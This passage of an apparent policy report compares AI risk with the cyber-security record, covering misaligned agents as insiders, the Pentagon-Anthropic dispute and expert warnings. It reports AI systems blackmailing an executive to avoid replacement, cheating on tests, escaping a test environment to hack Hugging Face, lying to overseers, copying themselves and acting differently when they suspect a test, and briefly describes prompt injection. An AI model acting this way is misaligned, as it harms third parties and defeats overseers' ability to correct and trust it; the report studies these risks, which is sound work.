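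Courts also punish one offender to warn others, but this may backfire with AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Nearly all of them copied a cheat when the record showed it as accepted, and most copied it even when it was shown as rejected. The rejection label was meant as a warning, but the record also contained a worked example of the cheat.

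A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. This is closer to a product recall than to a punishment, since it works even if the model doesn't care about the consequences. Fines and lawsuits can still deter the people who build and deploy models, but not the system that did the damage.

Closing the hole carries over better than the other steps, though not completely. Changing the engineer's password locks the thief out. But the agent exploited no hole, because it needed permission to delete files to do its job. The company could let it delete only files that nobody has opened for a month, or have a person approve each deletion. Both are sensible, familiar precautions, but they don't change the model's tendency to take shortcuts, which may well turn up in another form in the next task.

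The Hugging Face case also involved real security flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the agents left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, then used two flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets. These flaws were worth fixing whoever had found them. OpenAI's plan of action includes stronger network protections, but also closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and changes to how it trains them. A company that followed only the cyber routine would have strengthened its network protections and put the same models back to work.

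### How often authorized systems misbehave

The best-known early evidence is Anthropic's 2025 paper *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers at fictional companies, giving them email access and harmless business goals. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

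Developers have long since replaced these models, and the setting was artificial. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The study showed that a model could act against the organization that deployed it, but could not establish how often that would happen.

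More recent tests mostly measure a less dramatic behaviour, cheating on assigned work. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found this in every one of its capability tests. All five models in those tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time.

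The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes the test with the deleted file. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal gives the highest rates as 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

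These numbers are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Even so, no plausible error would close the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. If models differ by that much, cheating is not a fixed property of AI, and developers can presumably do a good deal to reduce it.

This evidence reveals little about deliberate hostility. An agent that deletes a file to free up space isn't trying to hurt the team that was using it. The tests measure how readily an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a goal somebody else set, not whether it has goals of its own that it would pursue against people. A low score is little reassurance either, because a model that meant harm would have no particular reason to cheat at routine tasks. Cheating may still be a warning sign, since Faisal mentions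 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But that link does not establish an intention behind either kind of behaviour.

An AI system can cause real harm without any hostility. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the AI Security Institute cites four recent reports of AI systems that carried out unsanctioned hacking, some of it against real targets, when told only to complete a test. The institute then put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking tests and saw such attacks more often than with two earlier OpenAI models. It had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what a customer would see. Gray Swan's best performer on office work is a later version of the same model. The versions and tasks differ, so the two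 findings don't conflict, but a good score on office work is evidently a poor guide to what happens in a hacking test.

### "Cyberspace safety"

Engineers worried about harm without an attacker long before there were AI agents. In 1991 the National Academy of Sciences' *Computers at Risk* called for more safety and reliability in computer systems, although it predicted that many disasters would come from intentional attacks. In *Cyberspace Security and Safety*, a draft for RAND, Hundley, Anderson and colleagues (1993) proposed a national programme to deal with both security and safety.

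Hundley and Anderson later defined cyberspace safety in terms of systems that "create unintended (potentially or actually) dangerous situations" for themselves or for the people and equipment around them. Hansen and Nissenbaum, who quote this definition, add that better programming can't remove the danger. With almost no changes, the definition would cover the agent that deleted the file.

The objection refutes the claim that computer experts had no concept of harm without an attacker. American policymakers left that concept out, and it was already fading in the researchers' own publicity. RAND's summary of Hundley and Anderson's article, *Emerging Challenge* (1996), has "safety" in the subtitle but mentions only crime, hostile actions and "bad actors". The difference that matters here is therefore the one between AI and cyber policy, which is much larger than the one between AI and computer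 science.

The old category doesn't quite cover a misaligned agent, though. When OpenAI's agents were blocked from the internet, they found a way through that OpenAI's engineers had not known about, whereas the Danish prescription server that broke down in 2007 simply stopped. Safety engineers mostly deal with failures that do not work around safeguards, while security engineers deal with opponents who do. A misaligned agent can work around safeguards without being anybody's opponent, so containing it requires the habits of both professions.

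### People who misuse AI

Much of the danger from AI does come from people. Gray Swan has tested 54 models for how well they resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and 20 for cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while attempts to get its help succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. These percentages measure different things, so they can't show which danger is greater. When a person is trying to build a weapon, investigators have someone to identify and prosecute, and the cyber precedent works as well as it ever did.

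Some cases involve both a human attacker and a system that misbehaves. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out with its own valid access. Faisal reports that these attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against one model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Such an attack would at first look much like misalignment to the company using the agent, since an authorized agent is doing something nobody there wanted. Monitoring what agents do helps with both problems, while catching the attacker helps only with prompt injection.

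The Hugging Face incident shows how closely the danger from human attackers and the danger from the system itself can be linked. OpenAI ran the test to measure how well its models could hack, which matters largely because criminals or foreign governments might use them. It disabled some safeguards so that the score would reflect the models' full ability. The models then caused the damage themselves, with no criminal or foreign government involved. Rules that take effect when a model becomes good at hacking would at least apply to both dangers, whichever one their drafters had in mind.

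The cyber precedent still partly applies to AI, because people can misuse AI systems. But a government could catch everyone who did so and still have AI agents that delete the wrong files or do something worse.

### Is a misaligned model just another insider?

Security agencies already recognize harm that involves no intruder. An insider is someone with legitimate access who does damage with it, and the American definition covers people who do so "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes a clerk who leaves secret papers on a train as well as a spy. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June memo from the AI testing organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that a misaligned model also meets the definition if it has authorized access and can take actions that could damage national security.

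AI models increasingly have access to sensitive systems. The Pentagon has put them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, lied to their overseers and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues concede that what models do in contrived tests may not recur in deployment, but they think the possibility is enough to justify preparing for it.

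If they are right, the four-step response to a cyberattack was the wrong comparison. An organization protects itself against its own staff with screening, monitoring and limits on access, none of which requires an enemy. Pistillo and colleagues want the equivalent for AI: adversarial tests suited to the job, continuous monitoring, and controls that still hold if a model gets past both. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer made a similar case in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust, and note that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Most American rules still refer to "a person".

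A good answer to the example of the thief and the agent is that a new employee in a hurry might have deleted the same file, and no one would have called that a cyberattack.

Pistillo and colleagues go further. They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders, and in their conclusion they say the same of the models themselves. They are plainly right about the damage, because a leaked document is just as public whoever leaked it. But they also use the claim to argue for applying methods that work on people to AI models, and that argument requires models and human insiders to be alike in more than the damage they cause.

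The comparison with human insiders is weaker when it comes to motive. People who deliberately harm their employer often want money or have a grievance, and the employer can look for signs of either. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to do well on a test, and a background check wouldn't look for that motive. In a commentary for RUSI, Martin and Mercer accept that personnel officers struggle to find reliable early signs of trouble even in people, and that nobody yet knows what to look for in AI. The comparison works better for careless harm, where motive never mattered much.

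A bigger difference is that AI systems can be copied. Dismissing a disloyal clerk usually solves the problem, but after an organization shuts down a misaligned agent, hundreds of copies of the same model may still be at work. Faisal puts the number of agents involved in the OpenAI incident at roughly 1,200, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. People also pick up bad habits from colleagues, but rarely at the rate Vaid found among AI agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

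Copying also has an advantage that the memo could have said more about. A developer can put a model through the same temptation a hundred times and count how often it gives in, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. Retraining then changes every future copy at once. Screening may therefore work better on models than it has on people, provided that models behave the same way in tests as they do at work. Anthropic's 2025 result is a reason not to count on that, because Claude Opus 4 behaved very differently when it took the situation for a test.

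Speed makes human supervision harder. The intrusion at Hugging Face unfolded over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed largely with AI. No human insider works at that pace, and a manager who reviews an agent's work on Monday may be far too late. But a criminal who uses AI agents can move just as fast, so speed doesn't distinguish misalignment from misuse.

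The claim is weakest on legal responsibility. A government can prosecute a spy and discipline a careless contractor, and the prospect of punishment helps keep other employees in line. A model can't be prosecuted or disciplined, so when an agent causes harm, responsibility has to fall on a person or organization, whether the developer, the company that deployed it or the employee who set the task. Insider-risk programmes help an agency notice and contain the harm, but they don't settle who should pay for it or who should have prevented it.

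The second expectation may still correctly predict what people will pay attention to. Even the trade press used the word "attackers" when writing about an intrusion that a company had set off by accident. As a guide to what would work, the cyber record is reliable for fixing vulnerabilities and, with help from insider-risk policy, for limiting access and monitoring behaviour. It is unreliable for attribution, because the victim may depend on the system's owner to come forward, and for deterrence, because there may be nobody to deter except the owner.

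## What changes when private firms own the source of the danger?

The third expectation is that AI policy will treat private owners as victims and partners, as American cyber policy did. Private ownership of the leading AI models does not refute this, because private companies also owned much of the infrastructure in the cyber case. The expectation depends on whether a company owns the thing people fear.

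### The target, the flaw and the capability

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved companies in three different positions. Hugging Face owned the target. The maker of Artifactory owned a flawed product, a software store whose flaw let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment. OpenAI owned the feared capability, because its models did the hacking. This division is this report's own inference, not one from the literature on cyber security or AI.

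Governments want banks and power companies to defend themselves better, and the companies want this too, since they lose money when attackers get in. Governments also want software makers to leave fewer flaws and fix them faster. The makers may resent the cost, but the fixes take away nothing that customers wanted. An AI laboratory is in a more awkward position because it sells the capability that people fear. A model that can find software weaknesses for an engineer to repair can also find them for a thief.

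In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Mythos too good at hacking for general release and gave access only to selected organizations, for defensive work. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that does this has already conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That goes too far, since a company can believe its product needs restrictions without believing the state should impose them. Still, Anthropic had to decide whether its own product was too dangerous to release, a decision that a bank protecting its systems from hackers never has to make.

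A laboratory can also be a target. If foreign spies try to steal a model's weights, the laboratory is a victim in the same sense as a bank that hackers attack. A government that helps the laboratory guard the weights is following the cyber pattern, so the third expectation holds well enough in this case.

### The bargain of 2003

*The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* made companies what Hansen and Nissenbaum call "co-responsible" for national security, without ordering them to do much. It also stated that the federal government should not "intrude into homes and small businesses" to secure networks, which helped answer critics who feared for privacy.

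In return, once cyber threats were treated as a security matter, companies could more easily call for stronger protection of intellectual property, tougher prosecution of computer crime and less anonymity online. Business and government could both believe they wanted the same thing.

Letting companies lead the response is harder to justify when the company is the source of the danger. A power company that neglects security suffers its own blackout, whereas an AI laboratory that releases a model too early may earn money from it while strangers bear most of the damage. In 2003, a good reason to let companies lead was that a bank's engineers know the bank's systems best. A laboratory's engineers also know their model best, but deferring to them means letting a company judge how dangerous its own product is.

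The bargain can survive some of this strain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving any outsider access to the model, and that it helped secure critical software at no cost to national security customers. This is much like the partnership imagined in 2003, though it came only weeks after the same government had declared Anthropic a danger to national security.

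### Dependence, control and refusal

When a company owns the capability, the government depends on it for the capability itself as well as for cooperation. States have built their own cyber weapons, but the Pentagon buys its most capable AI models from commercial laboratories. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

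Because only a few companies make the most capable models, governments can also exert control through them. In 2003 the White House had to appeal to every American who used a computer, whereas a government that wants to influence frontier AI can start with a handful of laboratories. An essay in The Cairo Review adds the cloud companies whose computers those laboratories rely on. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly told officials about a way around the safeguards of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, before the government temporarily restricted access to it in June 2026. The essay concludes that cloud companies may come to act as informal regulators.

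An owner can also refuse to sell, or sell only if the customer agrees not to use the product in certain ways. Anthropic set such conditions, which led to the most serious conflict so far between a government and an AI laboratory.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

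Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic held that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

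On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the company's designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, though he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The government later conceded that no law authorized the ban on contractors. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft. Michael was the under secretary who had both negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo assessing its risk.

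Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in the California court, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on the other law, by two votes to one.

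Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

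### What the government said it was afraid of

In his four-page memo, Michael warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press.

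The majority in the D.C. Circuit wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This is a serious argument about democracy. Few people would want the maker of a missile to choose its targets, and they might object to a software company's veto for the same reason.

Anthropic replied that it had no such veto. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and told it that the company had no objection to the operation. Once Anthropic delivers a model to a national security system, it can't see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from the claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other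 black-box model, leaving only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

The two courts interpreted laws with different wording. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Congress passed it after worrying in 2010 about attacks on military networks, and Lin read it as a law against covert acts and hacks, which an open contract dispute is not. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit interpreted a 2018 law that covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

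CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that much depended on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, backed Anthropic in court and has an obvious interest in the outcome. It complains that the majority turned a defence against foreign cyber espionage into a way to put pressure on suppliers.

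The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it wanted to punish criticism. The appeals court held that it acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Evidence supports both views. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in the autumn, before the public quarrel, and in January Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. But Michael's memo counted Anthropic's behaviour towards the press as increasing the risk, and a dispute over one contract does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The contract term probably started the conflict, and anger broadened the response.

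The appeals court's best factual point is that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude as well as writing them into contracts, and that the trained restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In the incident the government cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, a laboratory's choices remain in a model after the laboratory has lost all access to it. A customer can negotiate away a contract term, but it can find trained refusals only by testing and may miss some.

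But that worry applies to every laboratory, and the Pentagon was always free to buy from another. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The two sides agreed to a surprising extent about the technology but disagreed about who should decide what to do about it.

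Lin saw a contradiction in the government threatening to declare Anthropic essential to national security and then declaring it a threat. The two positions are less inconsistent than they sound, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a government that can't do without its product. Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later talks about using Mythos are much harder to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

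On this evidence, the third expectation fails when a laboratory refuses to allow a particular use of its model. The government treated Anthropic as an opponent, under laws written largely with foreign saboteurs in mind. This also strongly supports the second expectation, because officials who needed a legal ground for their complaint chose one that presented the company as hostile. But the dispute was mainly about the state's access to Claude, so it provides little evidence of how a government would treat a laboratory whose model had caused a disaster.

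### Would a state take over a laboratory?

Compelling a company to supply its product is a step towards taking control of the company. In March 2025, Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that a state takeover was far from inevitable. Leicht disagreed with *Superintelligence Strategy* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which both assumed that security agencies would soon play a leading part. Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does. For Leicht, it is a matter of degree and increases whenever decisions about AI move from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment.

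Leicht's main argument against a government takeover is that private investment might stop. Investors pay for ever larger models because they expect to sell useful products to ordinary customers, and a takeover would make those returns uncertain. Competition already pushes American laboratories forward, so they don't need officials to do it. The atomic bomb might never have existed without government money and direction, but computers and the internet became vital to the state without the state owning them. Leicht also doubted that a takeover would work politically, because the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted less government spending and interference.

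Leicht argues that so many people predicted a takeover because many of them stood to gain. A laboratory with close government ties and expensive security would be hard for a newcomer to displace. Defence companies could expect long contracts. Safety advocates might hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product would agree to regulate a strategic one. If enough influential people treat securitization as certain, others adapt their plans to it and help bring it about. Leicht also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that AI really does matter that much to national security.

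Events in 2026 support the argument about ownership. The leading laboratories remain private, and the Cairo Review judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalization. But Leicht also thought that the military value of general-purpose models was modest compared with their economic value. That now looks wrong, since the National Security Agency has reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

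The argument about cost also leaves out cheaper forms of pressure. Buying a laboratory would take a great deal of money, while designating one takes a memo and some letters. High costs may explain why the government did not take over Anthropic, but they gave it no reason to refrain from pressuring the company in other ways.

Leicht's claim that firms gain from security framing turned out to be true of only some firms. Anthropic's top secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, did not protect it. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Companies that accept the government's terms evidently gain from the framing. Competition, which Leicht saw as a reason for the state to keep out, made it easier for the Pentagon to punish a company that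 refused those terms.

The Cairo Review expects state control of American laboratories to grow in stages. Officials first demand information, through reports and tests of new models. They then make some training runs or releases conditional on permission. Later they draw the laboratories into classified work and claim priority in the use of computing power. Outright nationalization would come only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The essay names four things that could push Washington further along:

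- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger
- a major training run or release that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The essay calls Mythos an early version of the first, and the fight over Claude suggests that military dependence has begun. Neither has led to a takeover. A seizure would raise questions about compensation, liability, patents and the constitution that no court could settle quickly. The essay therefore predicts an arrangement like that of the defence industry, with private owners, public dependence and government priority in an emergency. Some politicians have gone further. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the laboratories, after the government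 took one in the chipmaker Intel.

The essay calls the early stages "soft nationalization", which is misleading because drug makers work under similar rules and are not usually described as nationalized. The term fits better once officials direct what a laboratory builds or who gets to use it. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic came close to that, but he did not carry it out.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies, so it has less need to seize them. It can steer laboratories through planning, procurement, registration rules and the allocation of computing power. Nationalizing a laboratory might also drive away its best researchers and cause it to fall behind, even with plenty of state computers. This is close to Leicht's argument about the United States, and it suggests that the drawbacks of a takeover do not come only from American politics.

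### Software makers, telephone companies and open models

A sceptic could say that none of this is new. Software makers have long been able to change the programs that armed forces rely on, and Lin herself observes that many suppliers of military software could try to slip in unwanted functions through an update. Telephone companies own lines that governments need, and a company that cut off the Pentagon would do more immediate damage than a laboratory that withheld Claude.

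The objection is right about dependence and refusal. A state that relies on a private supplier is exposed to that supplier's decisions, whatever it sells, and Anthropic arguably had less power than an ordinary software company because it could not update a model already in place. The objection is weaker on what governments fear. Officials worry about what someone might do to a telephone network or hide in a program, but they don't usually worry that the product itself will become too capable. Greater ability makes a frontier model both more valuable and more dangerous, so a government may want to buy it, restrict it and keep it from rivals at the same time. The partnership of 2003 never had to reconcile these aims, so it had no method for doing so.

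Open-weight models pose a different problem because their developers publish the weights, so anyone with powerful enough computers can run and alter them. Chinese companies have released many such models, and Amazon and the French company Mistral have released some too. A government can pressure a few laboratories, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. The Cairo Review adds that pressure on American laboratories may make matters worse, because customers who fear sudden intervention by Washington have a reason to switch to Chinese open models.

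How much this weakens control depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. If they are months behind, a government that controls the leading laboratories can delay the general use of a new capability by little more than those months. That may be enough time to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, as Anthropic's partners were trying to do with Mythos.

Open weights would also solve the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic. If the Pentagon ran a published model on its own computers, no company could withdraw it, and engineers could try to train out any refusals they found. Criminals and foreign governments could do the same with that model.

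## Who raises the alarm, and what evidence can they show?

The fourth expectation drawn from the cyber record was that experts would take AI out of political dispute, because few other people can judge their claims. Experts did raise the alarm in both cases, and with cyber threats they did so before anyone had suffered much harm.

The 1991 report *Computers at Risk* said "We are at risk" and warned that a terrorist might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". It acknowledged that no major attack had happened yet, but saw reason to believe "that our luck will soon run out". It also complained that most people had trouble grasping the danger because hardly anyone outside the profession had experienced a computer security incident. Hansen and Nissenbaum treat both moves as standard in securitizing talk: warning that disaster is close unless somebody acts, and saying that the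 audience is too complacent to notice. In 2002 the board that produced the report published a follow-up with the subtitle *Pay Now or Pay Later*. By then most Americans had experienced at least a scare about viruses or hackers, but the board thought the country had become less able and less willing to deal with the threat.

Some of the people who build AI now talk in much the same way. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can safely go on sale. The sources included more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

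Most computer scientists never talked like the board of 1991. They wanted programs with few serious bugs and systems that were hard for outsiders to break into. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as computer security plus securitization, and the securitization came largely from people in national security. Leading AI scientists needed less help from such people to raise the alarm, since many of them signed the 2023 extinction statement themselves.

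### People who warn about their own product

In the cyber case, the expert and the enemy were different people. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe a line between the good knowledge of the computer scientist and the bad knowledge of the hacker. Western officials and journalists had once seen the hacker as a geeky boy who enjoyed breaking codes, but came to see him as a thief, a vandal or even a terrorist. Computer scientists had helped build the insecure networks, but they were not planning to use them for crimes such as bank robbery.

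The employees in Mills's story are helping to build the models they fear. Some think researchers can still solve the problem of control, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some feared that the companies would put profit first, so this is partly a case of staff warning about their bosses. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

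The arrangement looks odd even to people inside the field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, who imagined that people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies. Filan said anyone watching might think something was going wrong.

Experts on cyber threats mostly asked the state to act against somebody else or to spend more on defence, whereas AI experts more often ask it to restrain their own field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier". *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company to a parliamentary committee, says that Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better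 AI systems. OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed limits for the whole industry, and Mills notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly praised the proposal.

A limit on every company is not pure self-restraint, though, because it also binds rivals, and a company that is ahead when the limit takes effect may well stay ahead. What a company does alone is a better test of whether it means what it says. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The delay presumably put the company at some disadvantage, but an outsider can't tell how much.

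### A quarrel in public

Computer scientists disagreed about how likely various cyberattacks were, but military and commercial secrecy hid much of the argument. AI experts argue publicly, often about one another's honesty.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The launch was deliberately timed for the day before Anthropic's public share sale, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Within a week the statement had more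 than 1,000 signatures.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers a rare coalition, and their views on AI do differ sharply. One signer, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another is Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies him with e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop faster. A third, Émile Torres, is a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much of the talk about AI and extinction.

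The signatories can't all believe the same thing about the danger, and the text they signed doesn't require them to. It attributes the warning about loss of control to Anthropic without quite endorsing it. Someone who thought the warning was nonsense could sign because of the hypocrisy, although the text also uses the word "reckless", which would be odd for that person to endorse. The signatures are good evidence that many prominent people distrust Anthropic, but much weaker evidence of how many share its fears.

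### Neutral experts and political ones

Hansen and Nissenbaum compare cyber experts with environmental experts, who also rely on technical knowledge. But people expect the public to know more about the environment than about computing. Opponents have also contested the evidence on global warming, population growth and resource depletion so often that many people see some environmental experts as political actors. Computer scientists kept their image as neutral specialists, apart from the "politicking" of politicians. The difference is in how the public came to see each group, which Hansen and Nissenbaum thought could change. They don't claim that computing is really more technical or less political than climate science.

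AI experts now look much more like the environmental group. Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to a circle that had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. But in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco against the AI race. Two people who signed the statement about Anthropic, Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, also co-founded the climate campaign 350.org.

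Advisers to governments have also had trouble staying neutral. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, was chairing ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, when he took a job with Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Officials had decided in August that Clifford could keep the public post if he stayed out of certain decisions. He resigned from it on 6 September, four days after the new job was announced, according to the science minister (McDonald, 2026). The exchange was about whether one person could serve both the public and a laboratory, which any voter can judge without assessing a technical claim about AI.

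Filan's joke about oil companies shows a limit to the comparison with environmental experts. Climate scientists do not usually work for oil companies, so a citizen who distrusts the industry can turn to the scientists, but many of the people who know most about AI work for the AI industry. Experts still have some authority, however. Anton Leicht counts their high credibility among the strongest assets of people who want AI to be safe, and worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin it. The fourth expectation was wrong to predict that experts would keep AI out of politics, but it may still hold for the evidence, if outsiders have to take the experts' word for that.

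### An alarmed public with other worries

The board of 1991 thought that its audience was not paying attention, but many Americans are already worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters, on balance, felt worse about AI than about ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

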